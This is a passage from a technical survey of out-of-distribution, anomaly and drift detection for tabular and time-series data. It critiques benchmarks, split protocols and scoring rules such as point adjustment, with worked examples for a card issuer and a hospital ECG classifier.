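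The same autoencoder's results range from excellent to useless across the rows of the table, and neither extreme should be taken at face value. When it separates the two databases, it may be detecting differences in how hospitals record data rather than differences between patients. The databases differ in both, and one of the six statistics is the number of measurements. An AUROC of 0.50, in turn, may reflect an impossible task rather than a poor detector. A patient of 69 need not look any different from one of 71, and no score can separate two populations that overlap almost completely in the available columns.

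Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and consider the multiplied rows fairer evidence that mild differences are still hard to detect, because multiplication makes those rows clearly different. This is true for most measurements, but zero stays zero at any factor, and a skewness of 0.1 multiplied by 10 becomes 1, which is not unusual. Some of the missing 0.10 at a factor of 1,000 may come from rows that the multiplication barely changed.

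The results also depend on the classifier. With MIMIC-IV patients as in-distribution and eICU patients as OOD, using the top probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.134 on the plain network, 0.195 on the ResNet and 0.661 on the transformer. But on a two-column toy problem, even the transformer became more confident with distance from the data in some directions.

A detector that works on one kind of OOD row can fail on another. A normalizing flow trained on eICU patients separated them perfectly from MIMIC-IV patients. When trained on MIMIC-IV patients first admitted to a cardiovascular unit, it had an AUROC of 0.318 on patients first admitted elsewhere, while a variational autoencoder reached 0.797. An average over all the tests would hide this failure. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, a doctoral thesis (Azizmalayeri, 2026), still concludes that detectors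 find obvious cases and struggle with subtle ones.

### Why random splits flatter detectors

In the medical tests, an unfamiliar group of patients counts as OOD. A card issuer needs a different definition, because it gains new customers every week and expects the classifier to handle them. An alarm on a new customer's ordinary purchase is a false alarm.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, study this problem for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. They use "entity" to mean whatever a group of rows belongs to, such as a customer, patient, seller or block of time. In their setting, a detector should accept rows of known classes from new entities and flag rows of an unknown class. The paper is a preprint that states several theorems without giving the proofs.

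Researchers often split a table into training and test rows at random. Most customers then have payments on both sides, so the normal test rows look more familiar than a new customer's payments will look in use. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the normal test rows and a share $\tau$ of the OOD test rows come from new entities. Write $A_{fn}$ for the AUROC when the normal rows come from familiar entities and the OOD rows from new ones, and define the other three combinations likewise. With the detector and its context fixed, the measured AUROC is a weighted average:

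$$A = (1-\pi)(1-\tau)A_{ff} + (1-\pi)\,\tau A_{fn} + \pi(1-\tau)A_{nf} + \pi\tau A_{nn}$$

This follows from the definition of AUROC. A random split has a $\pi$ close to 0. For a service that receives only new entities, the relevant value is $A_{nn}$.

On six tasks, Wu and colleagues used an entity split, keeping the OOD rows but replacing the normal test rows from familiar entities with normal rows from new ones. AUROC fell for all eight detectors, by 0.052 for the isolation forest and by 0.158 for the Mahalanobis distance on TabPFN's internal representation. The ranking of the detectors also changed, so an issuer that picks the detector that scores best on a random split may pick the wrong one.

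Their clearest example is a table for recognising the phases of a gesture. TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 on known phases from familiar entities, 0.76 on a phase missing from the context, and 0.51 on known phases from new entities. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore flag the new entities before the missing phase, and its AUROC on this table was 0.177.

To explain the drop from 0.98 to 0.51, they analyse a simplified predictor in which each context row $x_i$ votes for its class $y_i$ with a weight $\beta$ that shrinks with distance:

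$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\alpha \pi_y + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x - x_i\rVert)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]}{\alpha + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x - x_i\rVert)}$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the prior probability of class $y$, $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 when row $i$ has class $y$ and 0 otherwise. With four equally likely classes and $\alpha = 1$, if the rows around a familiar customer all have the same class and their weights add up to 49, the confidence is $49.25/50 = 0.985$. If a new customer lies farther away and the weights add up to 0.5, the confidence is $0.75/1.5 = 0.5$, even though every vote still goes to the right class. Far from the context, the confidence approaches the prior, which is the opposite of what happens in a ReLU network.

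This model explains only half of the problem, because it also predicts low confidence for an unknown class far from the context, yet TabPFN gave the unknown gesture a confidence of 0.76. On three other tables, its confidence even rose with distance from the context. The researchers suggest that a model built to tell known classes apart may discard the features in which an unknown class differs. A distance in the original columns keeps those features, and on the gesture table it had an AUROC of 0.867. But distances have a weakness too, since a customer with unusual habits is far from everyone else whatever he buys.

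Detection seems to worsen less with classifiers trained in the usual way than with foundation models. The top-probability score performed 8.5 to 9.2 points worse on new entities than on familiar ones with three foundation models, compared with 5.1 points worse with CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, and 2.1 with TabM, a neural network for tables.

### Calibration on held-out entities

A foundation model needs no retraining when its context changes, so deleting a familiar customer's rows from the context makes that customer new to the model. Wu and colleagues' proposed method, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), uses this to learn what scores normal payments by new customers receive.

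It divides the entities in the context into at most five groups, removes one group at a time and scores its rows against the rest. For every score $t$, this gives a reference distribution $\hat F_t$ for known classes and new entities. CCD then replaces the raw score of a test row with

$$u_t(x) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\hat F_t(t(x))\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile into standard deviations of a Gaussian. A payment farther from the context than 97.5% of the held-out customers' payments gets a value of 1.96.

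CCD applies this to three distances. The first is the average distance to the ten nearest context rows. The second is the same average, computed only along the directions that separate the known classes, so a new customer's irrelevant habits count for less. The third is a Mahalanobis distance in the model's internal representation. To weight the distances, CCD repeats the scoring with random fifths of the rows removed, which leaves most customers partly in the context. It then estimates the probability $\hat S$ that a row from a held-out customer scores higher than one from a familiar customer. The weight is proportional to $1 - 2\lvert \hat S - \tfrac12 \rvert$. A distance that scores both kinds of customer alike has $\hat S = 0.5$ and gets full weight, and one with $\hat S = 0.9$ gets a fifth of that.

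The weighted sum of the distances, rescaled to variance 1, is $v(x)$. CCD combines it with the calibrated lack of confidence $u_c(x)$:

$$s(x) = \frac{v(x) + a\,u_c(x)}{1+a}$$

The weight $a$ is the share of held-out rows on which the model's confidence is above 0.9. If few rows reach that level, low confidence is weak evidence that a row is OOD, so it gets little weight. The calibration uses no OOD data, but it assumes that future customers resemble those in the context, which might not be true of customers from a newly acquired bank.

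NEO-Tab, a benchmark built to test CCD, has 14 tabular datasets with at least three classes each. For each dataset, the context omits a small class, usually the smallest, which serves as the unknown class. All test rows come from new entities. The table compares the mean AUROC of some of the 17 detectors under both kinds of split.

| Detector | Random split | New entities |
|---|---|---|
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 |
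| Mahalanobis distance on TabPFN's representation | 0.856 | 0.736 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.786 | 0.742 |
| Isolation forest | 0.713 | 0.705 |
| Top probability | 0.676 | 0.566 |
| ECOD, which scores each column separately | 0.625 | 0.631 |

The Mahalanobis distance beats nearest neighbours by seven points on random splits but narrowly loses on new entities. ECOD and a one-class support vector machine both score slightly higher on new entities than on random splits, so the paper's closing statement that random splits overestimate every detector's performance is too strong for these 14 tables.

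CCD beat the main baseline, a nearest-neighbour score with $k$ tuned to make the score least sensitive to new entities, by 7.4 points on average and on 12 of the 14 tables (p = 0.0012). It also scored 6.9 points higher than TabPFN used as an unsupervised outlier detector, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.17).

CCD is not yet dependable as an alarm. At a TPR of 95%, its average FPR was 50%, and its AUROC on the worst table was 0.488. When the second-smallest class was the unknown one, its average AUROC fell to 0.689, against 0.641 for the tuned nearest neighbours. The elaborate weighting of the distances also matters little, since equal weights lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The same team designed the method and the benchmark, and developed CCD on other entities from the same tables. An independent test on tables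 not used to develop CCD would be more convincing.

### Outlier detection without class labels

Outlier detection, a neighbouring task, has much larger benchmarks. *MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,446 datasets. In 790 of them, the outliers are real events such as fraud or equipment faults. Another 856 come from classification tables, with one class set against the rest, and 800 are synthetic. The training part of each dataset contains only normal rows.

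The collection is a response to the weaknesses of ADBench, the usual benchmark, which has only 57 datasets. Ding and colleagues point out that three seemingly unrelated methods do about equally well on it. One is plain nearest-neighbour distance. Another uses a diffusion model in theory, but its practical version ranks rows exactly as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours does. The third is FoMo-0D, a network pretrained on artificial outliers drawn from Gaussians with inflated variances. All three suit outliers that look like Gaussian noise spread over every column, so the researchers infer that most outliers in ADBench are of this kind. They also note that most methods exceed an AUROC of 0.90 on ADBench's fraud dataset, which leaves little room to compare them.

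In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) built OutFormer, a successor to FoMo-0D, and pretrained it only on synthetic tables with labelled outliers. Some of these outliers were extreme, and others only broke the usual relations between columns. Like TabPFN, OutFormer uses a context table, but its table contains only normal rows. On ADBench, its average rank among 12 methods was 4.0, against 5.1 for nearest neighbours. Its advantages over nearest neighbours (p = 0.06) and an adapted TabPFN (p = 0.12) do not meet the paper's own significance threshold of p ≤ 0.05, although the paper describes OutFormer as significantly better than all the other methods on ADBench.

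In the pretraining experiments, the results again depended heavily on the choice of abnormal rows. A version trained only on outliers with broken dependence between columns had an AUROC of 0.994 on new outliers of the same kind and 0.748 on outliers from Gaussian mixtures.

These figures don't measure how well a detector would protect the issuer's classifier. An outlier benchmark for fraud treats legitimate payments as normal and every fraud as an outlier. For the issuer's classifier, a familiar type of fraud is in-distribution, so flagging it as OOD is an error. The classifier may also correctly classify an outlier such as the grand piano. Without class labels, a detector also cannot use the classifier's confidence or identify which differences between rows matter for the classes. On NEO-Tab, OutFormer had a mean AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.742 for nearest neighbours. This doesn't contradict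 its results on ADBench, because there it did not have to accept new entities while flagging unknown classes.

### A fair test for the card-transaction classifier

The issuer's classifier has only two classes, so the issuer cannot leave one out as NEO-Tab does. It can instead leave out a kind of payment, such as all fuel-card payments or one type of fraud. The omission has to be complete, because if fuel-card payments remain in the data used to set the column scaling or the list of merchant types, they have already influenced the detector.

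The customers should fall into three separate groups, one for training the classifier and detector, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. The test payments should also come from later months than the training payments, as they will in use. The OOD rows need the same separation from the training data. On the six tasks of Wu and colleagues, 62 to 92% of the OOD rows in the usual split came from entities that were also in the training data. They also warn against ranking scores within the test batch, which makes a detector seem more tolerant of new entities than it is. Each payment should be scored independently of the other test payments. For the ECG classifier, the same rules apply to patients and perhaps recording devices.

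The issuer should test on several kinds of OOD payment and report a separate result for each. Besides the omitted kinds, it could multiply amounts by 2, 10 and 100, and discard rows that this leaves unchanged. It should choose the detector on some kinds and report the result on others, because when many detectors are compared on one test, the best score is partly due to luck. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, propose practical tests for choosing a detector for a particular medical dataset, and the issuer likewise needs to choose one for its own data. Any such comparison should include a tuned nearest-neighbour score and an isolation forest, since more complicated methods often fail to beat them.

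The issuer can check whether the detector is poor or the task is impossible by training an ordinary classifier on labelled payments to separate fuel-card payments from the rest, then testing it on new customers. If even this classifier reaches an AUROC of only 0.55, the columns probably contain too little information for any detector to separate them well.

Small samples also make the results unreliable. With 30 independent OOD payments, an observed TPR of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The estimate is even less certain if the 30 payments come from only three customers, so the issuer should repeat the test with different customers left out.

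Most of the issuer's payments come from existing customers, so a test on new customers alone would overestimate the daily number of alarms. The issuer should measure the FPR for each group and weight the results by each group's share of actual traffic. Suppose new customers make 10% of normal payments, and the detector flags 5.5% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall FPR is 1%, which may look acceptable, but 55% of the false alarms fall on new customers.

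## How are unusual time series detected, and how is the detection measured?

A detector for a table checks one row at a time, but for a time series the hospital must first choose whether to check single readings, stretches of a recording or whole recordings. In a day-long ECG, it might want to find a single false reading from a loose electrode, or twenty seconds in which the heart races. For its classifier, which receives short recordings, it needs to check whether the whole recording belongs to any class in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) illustrates the difference between an anomaly and an OOD recording with a program that recognises movements. A runner's stumble is an anomaly inside a recording of a known class, whereas a recording of her falling is OOD because it shows none of the known activities. Detecting drift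 across many recordings requires tests on batches or streams.

Alibi Detect has three detectors made for time series. Two flag points, and the third can flag either points or a whole window. None uses the classifier or its classes.

### Points that break a pattern

Spectral Residual, which Microsoft researchers published in 2019, looks for abrupt changes in a series with one variable and needs no training. It begins with a Fourier transform, which expresses the series as a sum of waves, with an amplitude $A(f)$ and a phase $P(f)$ for each frequency $f$. It then compares the logarithm of each amplitude with the average over neighbouring frequencies:

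$$R(f) = \log A(f) - \overline{\log A}(f)$$

This difference is the spectral residual. The detector combines it with the original phases and transforms it back into a series, called the saliency map:

$$S(t) = \left| \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left[e^{R(f) + iP(f)}\right](t) \right|$$

The score of each point is the relative height of the map above its own recent average $\bar S(t)$:

$$s(t) = \frac{S(t) - \bar S(t)}{\bar S(t)}$$

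If the saliency is 1.2 and the recent average is 0.3, the score is 3. The method works because a daily cycle concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, while a one-point spike spreads its energy evenly over all of them. Comparing each amplitude with those at neighbouring frequencies shrinks the cycle relative to the spike.

In monitoring, the newest point matters most, but it sits at the edge of the series, where the transform is least reliable. Alibi Detect therefore extrapolates a few points from the recent slope and adds them to the end. The method detects long anomalies poorly. If an electrode comes off, the score jumps when the signal drops to a flat line, but doesn't stay high because the flat line has no abrupt changes. The method probably also works better on a smooth series, such as the number of payments per minute, than on a raw ECG, where every heartbeat has a sharp peak.

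`OutlierProphet` compares each value with a forecast instead. Prophet, a forecasting package from Facebook, models a series as the sum of a trend, seasonal cycles, holiday effects and noise. For each time $t$ it gives a lower limit $l(t)$ and an upper limit $u(t)$, and the score of the observed value $y(t)$ is its distance outside them:

$$s(t) = \max\big(y(t) - u(t),\; l(t) - y(t)\big)$$

Suppose the issuer expects between 9,000 and 11,000 payments from 18:00 to 19:00 on a Friday. A count of 12,500 scores 1,500 and raises an alarm, while 10,000 scores −1,000. Unlike Spectral Residual, this detector can catch a value that is normal overall but unusual for the hour, such as a Friday-evening payment count at 04:00 on a Monday.

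The detector's `threshold` setting is the probability that the interval should cover, 0.8 by default. At that setting, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would flag 20% of normal hours, or almost five a day. At 0.99 it would flag one or two a week. Users also have to refit the model as new data arrive, so the detector is impractical for fast streams. Both detectors can flag an unusual hour for the issuer, but they can't identify which payments made it unusual.

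### Heartbeats that a network cannot rebuild

`OutlierSeq2Seq` is an autoencoder for sequences. Its encoder is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, and a bidirectional one processes the sequence both forwards and backwards. A second LSTM starts from the encoder's final state and is trained to reproduce the sequence.

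Some parts of a normal heartbeat are harder to rebuild than others. Around the steep main peak, a tiny shift in time causes a large error. The detector therefore includes a small network that predicts the usual error $\hat e_t$ from the decoder's state at each step, and subtracts it:

$$s_t = (x_t - \hat x_t)^2 - \hat e_t$$

If the usual squared error is 0.09 at the peak and 0.001 between beats, a squared error of 0.05 scores −0.04 at the peak and 0.049 between beats. The user can set an alarm for single steps or for the average over the window.

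Seldon demonstrates this detector on 5,000 heartbeats, each stretched or compressed to 140 values. The detector trains on the most common of five classes, which covers almost 60% of the beats, and should flag the other four. The example shows how to use the software, but it provides little evidence of how the detector would perform in a hospital. All the beats come from one long recording of one patient with heart failure, so the test contains no new patients. Giving every beat the same length removes its duration, which helps show whether the beat came too early. The outliers also belong to classes that a classifier would have been trained on, as in the outlier benchmarks for fraud.

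### The seasonal ratio

Belkhouja and colleagues designed seasonal ratio scoring for whole recordings. It assumes that every series of class $y$ consists of one fixed pattern plus a remainder, $x = S_y + r$. To find the pattern, it joins the training series of the class end to end and applies STL, a standard procedure that separates a repeating season from trend and noise. For a class of heartbeats, the "season" is the typical beat. Real beats differ in speed and position, so an optional step stretches, shrinks or shifts each series to align it with the pattern.

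Two conditional variational autoencoders, which estimate how probable an input is for a given class, then learn the distributions of the full series and of the remainders. For a new series, the detector takes the classifier's predicted class $\hat y$ and computes

$$SR(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \hat y)}{p(x - S_{\hat y} \mid \hat y)}$$

Belkhouja and colleagues expect a ratio of 1 for in-distribution series and a different value for out-of-distribution ones. The detector flags a series if its ratio is too far above or below the training mean.

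This reasoning has a gap because the pattern is a constant, and subtracting a constant moves a distribution without changing its shape. With exact densities, the ratio would be 1 for every input, OOD or not, so any separation must come from the two networks' different errors on unfamiliar series. The pseudocode also differs from the formula because it divides log-likelihoods instead of likelihoods. For log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −990, the pseudocode gives 1.01, while the formula gives about 0.00005.

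The case for the method rests on its results in 20 comparisons between datasets of the same domain, where the aligned version was best in 70% and tied for best in another 20%. But it did badly on the two ECG datasets, with an AUROC of 0.67 whichever one was used as normal data and the other as OOD. Likelihood regret, a slower method that runs new training steps on a variational autoencoder for every input, reached 0.97 and 0.86. These scores contradict the claim in the paper's text that likelihood regret always loses in same-domain tests. One of the ECG datasets is about atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that a fixed pattern per class may describe poorly.

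The comparisons also contain an artefact, because the OOD series come from other datasets and Belkhouja and colleagues clipped them or padded them with zeros to match the size of the normal data. In one test, the normal data were recordings of mouth movements during speech, with 9 channels of 144 steps, and the OOD data were pen strokes, with 2 channels of 8 steps. After padding, almost 99% of each OOD input was zeros. Counting zeros would probably have detected these inputs better than either the seasonal ratio (AUROC 0.95) or likelihood regret (0.66).

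### Unknown classes from the same dataset

Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) object in *TS-OOD* that series from different sources can be too easy to tell apart. They took 13 datasets from the UEA archive, a public collection of labelled multichannel series on subjects from handwriting to road traffic. They treated half of the classes in each dataset as ID and the other half as OOD, so both halves had the same sensors, series length and preprocessing.

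They trained three kinds of network on the ID classes: a ResNet with one-dimensional convolutions, a transformer and an LSTM. They then tested eight scores from research on other kinds of data. Six of these, including the top probability, use the network's outputs, gradients or activations. The other two model the distribution of its internal features $h(x)$. One is the Mahalanobis distance. The other, deep feature modelling (DFM), fits a principal component analysis to the features of each class $k$ and measures what its components $V_k$ cannot rebuild:

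$$s_k(x) = \left\lVert (I - V_kV_k^\top)\,(h(x)-\mu_k) \right\rVert^2$$

Most of the scores did poorly on time series. DFM did best across the three networks, both with the components and with a one-class support vector machine in their place. The ResNet gave the best average results and the LSTM clearly the worst. DFM takes a fraction of a millisecond per series, but like the linear autoencoder, it can't detect deviations along the retained components.

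Gungor and colleagues also tried contrastive training, which teaches the network to give altered copies of a series similar features. This works only if the alterations preserve the meaning of the series, and it isn't obvious which ones do. Unlike a mirrored photograph of a cat, a heartbeat recording played backwards no longer represents the same thing. The best of the seven alterations, a smooth distortion of the signal's height, averaged an AUROC of 0.634 across the detection methods. On one dataset of hand movements, using this distortion rather than random noise changed the AUROC by 0.15. Contrastive training improved the average AUROC by 4.3%, mostly by improving two of the weaker detection scores.

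The classifiers may partly explain the weak results. They were right only 74% of the time on known classes and had little training data. The handwriting dataset, for instance, has 150 training series for 26 classes, about six per class. DFM's AUROC had a correlation of 0.885 with the classifier's accuracy, compared with 0.491 for the top probability. Gungor and colleagues take this as a sign that distance and density scores suit time series better. But a correlation shows only that a score does better where the classifier does better, and a score that detects poorly can still have a high correlation. In practice, a hospital with an inaccurate ECG classifier shouldn't expect much from a detector built on that classifier's features.

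### Each dataset against all the others

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for testing across datasets rather than splitting one dataset by class. They say a split by class unrealistically assumes that ID and OOD series are recorded under identical conditions. They use all 158 datasets in the UEA archive and its single-channel counterpart, the UCR archive. They treat each dataset in turn as ID and all the others as OOD. Datasets from the same kind of source, such as two sets of ECGs, count as near-OOD and the rest as far-OOD.

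Their detector, HyperTF, contains two networks. One reads the series and the other reads the logarithms of its Fourier amplitudes. Each produces a feature vector $z$ that the method rescales to length 1, which places it on a sphere. Every class $c$ has a direction $\mu_c$ on this sphere, and training maximises the probability of the correct class,

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\mu_c^\top z/\tau}}{\sum_r e^{\mu_r^\top z/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.025$$

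while an extra term pulls the two networks' vectors for the same series together. The formula follows from the assumption that each class forms a round cluster about its direction, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian.

These probabilities make a poor detection score because they depend only on the differences between the cosines $\mu_c^\top z$. With two classes, cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 give a confidence of 98%, and so do cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, even though the second input is far from both classes. Lunardi and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance between normalised features. In a version of HyperTF that was also trained on outliers from other datasets, this distance had an AUROC of 0.982 on near-OOD series from the UEA archive, compared with 0.469 for the top probability.

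The table gives the AUROC without such outliers. SSD+ is an earlier method that combines contrastive training with a Mahalanobis distance. The last two columns show the far-OOD results for the ECG group.

| Method | UCR, near | UEA, near | UCR, ECG | UEA, ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.700 | 0.322 |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.970 | 0.912 |
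| SSD+ | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| HyperTF | 0.939 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.952 |

HyperTF is clearly ahead on near-OOD series with several channels, roughly level with SSD+ on single-channel ones, and slightly behind it on ECGs. The two views of the signal contribute less than one would expect from the paper's title. When Lunardi and colleagues added the components one by one, a learned projection of the input channels raised the near-OOD AUROC on UEA from 0.947 to 0.976. Adding the frequency network and its alignment term left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.975, although it improved detection with a nearest-neighbour score.

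Whether these tests resemble a fault that the hospital might meet depends on which datasets are paired. The UCR archive contains the heartbeats from Seldon's example, but also outlines of leaves and Italy's daily electricity demand. The protocol resamples every OOD series to the length of the ID series, so an electricity record with 24 values is stretched to the heartbeat's 140 and becomes a chain of straight lines with about six steps each. A detector can recognise this smoothness without modelling heartbeats. The closest real fault would be a cable in the wrong socket or a feed from the wrong device. Such faults do happen and are worth catching, but simple range checks would catch many of them.

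Other pairs of datasets are impossible to tell apart. FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain differ only in the number of training series, and three of the GunPoint datasets contain the same recordings with different labels. The protocol excludes only the ID dataset itself, so it counts the matching datasets as near-OOD, and the correct AUROC for these pairs is 0.5. This may be one reason the better methods score so similarly on UCR.

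Near-OOD pairs of ECG datasets resemble the hospital's situation more closely, because they differ in patients and equipment as well as classes. But the hospital does not want alarms merely because a patient or device is new. TS-OOD's split by class avoids this problem but does not test for changes of equipment. A better test for the hospital would omit classes, as TS-OOD does, and also use an entity split by patient. The hospital could test faults separately by adding electrode noise, swapping leads or changing the sampling rate in its own recordings.

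### Faulty benchmarks

Researchers disagree even about how to count a successful detection of an anomaly within a long series, and the benchmark data are part of the problem. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh examined popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others, and found that most of the individual series have at least one of four flaws. Some anomalies are so obvious that a trivial rule finds them, some series contain unrealistically many anomalies, and some labels are wrong. In other series, the anomaly tends to come at the end because the recording stopped when the machine broke, so a detector that always flags the last point scores well.

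Wu and Keogh also built a replacement, now called the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each of its 250 series contains a single anomaly, so a detector can be judged by whether its highest score falls on that anomaly. However, many of the anomalies are artificial, and the hospital cannot assume that a patient's recording contains exactly one.

### Credit for points that the detector missed

The dispute is also about a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one point in an anomalous stretch, the rule counts the whole stretch as flagged. This is sensible when one alarm during an episode is enough for staff to react. However, *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows that even random scores can match the best published methods under this rule.

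Suppose a series of 10,000 points contains one anomaly of 100 points, and a detector flags each point at random with a probability of 1%. The probability that it hits the anomaly at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$$

Point adjustment then counts all 100 anomalous points as detected. The detector has also flagged about 99 normal points, so its precision is 100/199, or 50%, and its TPR is 100%. Their harmonic mean, F1, is the usual summary and comes to 0.67. Without the adjustment, one correct point and 99 false ones give an F1 of 0.01. Longer anomalies inflate the score more. With a single anomaly of 500 points, the same random detector flags at least one of them with a probability of 99.3%, and its F1 is then 0.91.

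The rule also inflates the results of real detectors. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the rule raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 with the same predictions.

PA%K, one of several repairs, adjusts a stretch only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. Another repair computes precision from the original alarms and counts each anomaly once for the TPR. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends this one when a single warning is enough. The table shows the F1 of two detectors on the series with the 100-point anomaly. One is the random detector after a single lucky hit, and the other raises exactly one alarm, at the right time.

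| Scoring rule | Random detector | One correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Original precision, TPR by anomaly | 0.02 | 1.00 |

PA%K removes the undeserved credit, but it also gives almost no credit to a detector that would be very useful to a hospital. Only the last rule distinguishes between the two detectors.

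None of these rules depends on when the alarm comes, although an alarm in the last second of an anomaly is of little use. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) therefore counts a detection only if it comes within the first $k$ steps of the anomaly. With $k = 10$, the random detector's chance of a hit falls from 63% to 10%. The benchmark also offers a version of point adjustment that counts each anomaly as one event, regardless of its length.

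Other measures avoid choosing a threshold. VUS, the volume under the surface, averages the area under a curve over buffers of different widths around each anomaly, so that an alarm just outside the label still earns something. But a wider buffer also makes a chance hit more likely. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score $V_{\text{rand}}$ that a random detector would get:

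$$\mathrm{Adj}(V) = \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

If the maximum is 1 and a random detector averages 0.3, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.43.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacements for point adjustment on six benchmarks, including the UCR Anomaly Archive. A measure failed on a series if random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's result. With one random run per series, no measure failed on more than 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of several random runs, Affiliation-F1, which rates alarms by their distance in time from an anomaly, failed on a quarter of the series after three runs and on 98% after 41. Measures based on the ROC curve, which is used to compute AUROC, failed on more than a quarter after about ten runs. The failure rates of PA%K and the measures based on precision hardly changed, except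 on one benchmark.

AUROC is easy to inflate, and a small calculation suggests why. If a random score changes slowly, all the points in a short anomaly get roughly the same score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The AUROC of one run can then be anything between 0 and 1, and the best of ten runs averages 0.91. A researcher who reports the best of ten settings tried on the test data benefits from the same kind of luck. Precision-based measures are inflated less. If the anomaly makes up 1% of the series, an AUROC of 0.91 means that 9% of the normal points score above it, so a threshold low enough to catch the anomaly has a precision of only 10%.

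Point adjustment does not affect the tests on whole recordings, because each recording counts once. For continuous monitoring, the hospital can report the share of episodes that the detector flags within, say, thirty seconds and the number of false alarms per patient per day, both of which its staff would recognise. At 60 beats a minute, a detector that checks every beat with an FPR of 1% raises 864 false alarms per patient per day. *Position* (2024) calls for complex methods to be tested against simpler baselines, and a moving average with a fixed limit would be an obvious first baseline here.

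## How does one test whether a batch of new data has drifted?

A two-sample test reduces the difference between a batch and the reference data to a single number $t$, the test statistic. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a statistic at least this large,

$$p = P(T \ge t \mid \text{same distribution})$$

where $T$ is the value that the statistic would take on another pair of samples. With an alarm level of 0.05, false alarms add up if the issuer tests every day. A small p-value doesn't mean a large change, since in a batch of a million payments even a trivial change gives a tiny one. A large p-value may only mean that the batch was too small.

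The tests differ mainly in which changes affect the statistic. The simplest react only to changes within single columns.

### One column at a time

For a numeric column, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of values at or below each point $z$ in the two samples and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_z \left| F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

Suppose 62% of the reference payments and 55% of the new ones are for at most 40 euros, and the gap is smaller at every other amount, so $D$ is 0.07. With 1,000 rows in each sample, chance alone produces a $D$ above 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 200 rows in each, the limit is 0.136, so the test misses the same change. $D$ depends only on the order of the values, so it is the same whether the issuer records euros, cents or logarithms.

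Categories have no order, so the chi-squared test compares counts. For each category and sample, it takes the observed count $O$ and the count $E$ that one would expect if both samples had the same mix:

$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

If 300 of 1,000 reference payments and 350 of 1,000 new ones are online, the expected counts are 325 online and 675 offline in each sample. This gives an $X^2$ of 5.7 and a p-value of 0.017.

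Alibi Detect combines the two tests in its `TabularDrift` class. According to Seldon's *Mixed-type tabular data*, the detector applies the KS test to numeric columns and the chi-squared test to categorical ones, and it can return a p-value for each column. The user has to specify which columns are categorical, or the detector will treat merchant codes as quantities. The user can also list their possible values or let the detector infer them from the reference data, but an inferred list omits any merchant type that first appears later.

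### Many columns, many false alarms

If the issuer tests 20 independent columns at 5% each, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a column raises an alarm only if its p-value is below $0.05/20 = 0.25\%$. The probability of at least one false alarm then falls to 4.9% if the columns are independent. It cannot exceed 5% even if they depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive, so the change in online payments, with its p-value of 0.017, would no longer raise an alarm.

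`TabularDrift` uses this correction by default and offers the false discovery rate (FDR) procedure as an alternative. FDR sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, the next with 0.75%, and so on. If any p-value is below its limit, the procedure flags that column and all those with smaller p-values. Three columns with p-values of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.007 raise an alarm under FDR, because 0.007 is below 0.0075, but not under Bonferroni, where all three are above the 0.25% limit. FDR is therefore well suited to detecting small changes in several columns. The detector can also report drift column by column, but Seldon notes that it applies no correction in this mode, so an issuer that reacts to any flagged column again has a 64% chance of a false alarm.

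### Changes in how columns vary together

In the issuer example, the payment amount and the customer's average amount are each standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation flips to −0.9, large payments now come from customers who normally spend little, but each column on its own is still standard normal. No test of single columns can detect the flip, however many rows it gets, and any alarm it raises is a false one. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which column-by-column KS tests did about as well as chance when only the correlation changed, while kernel tests did not have this problem.

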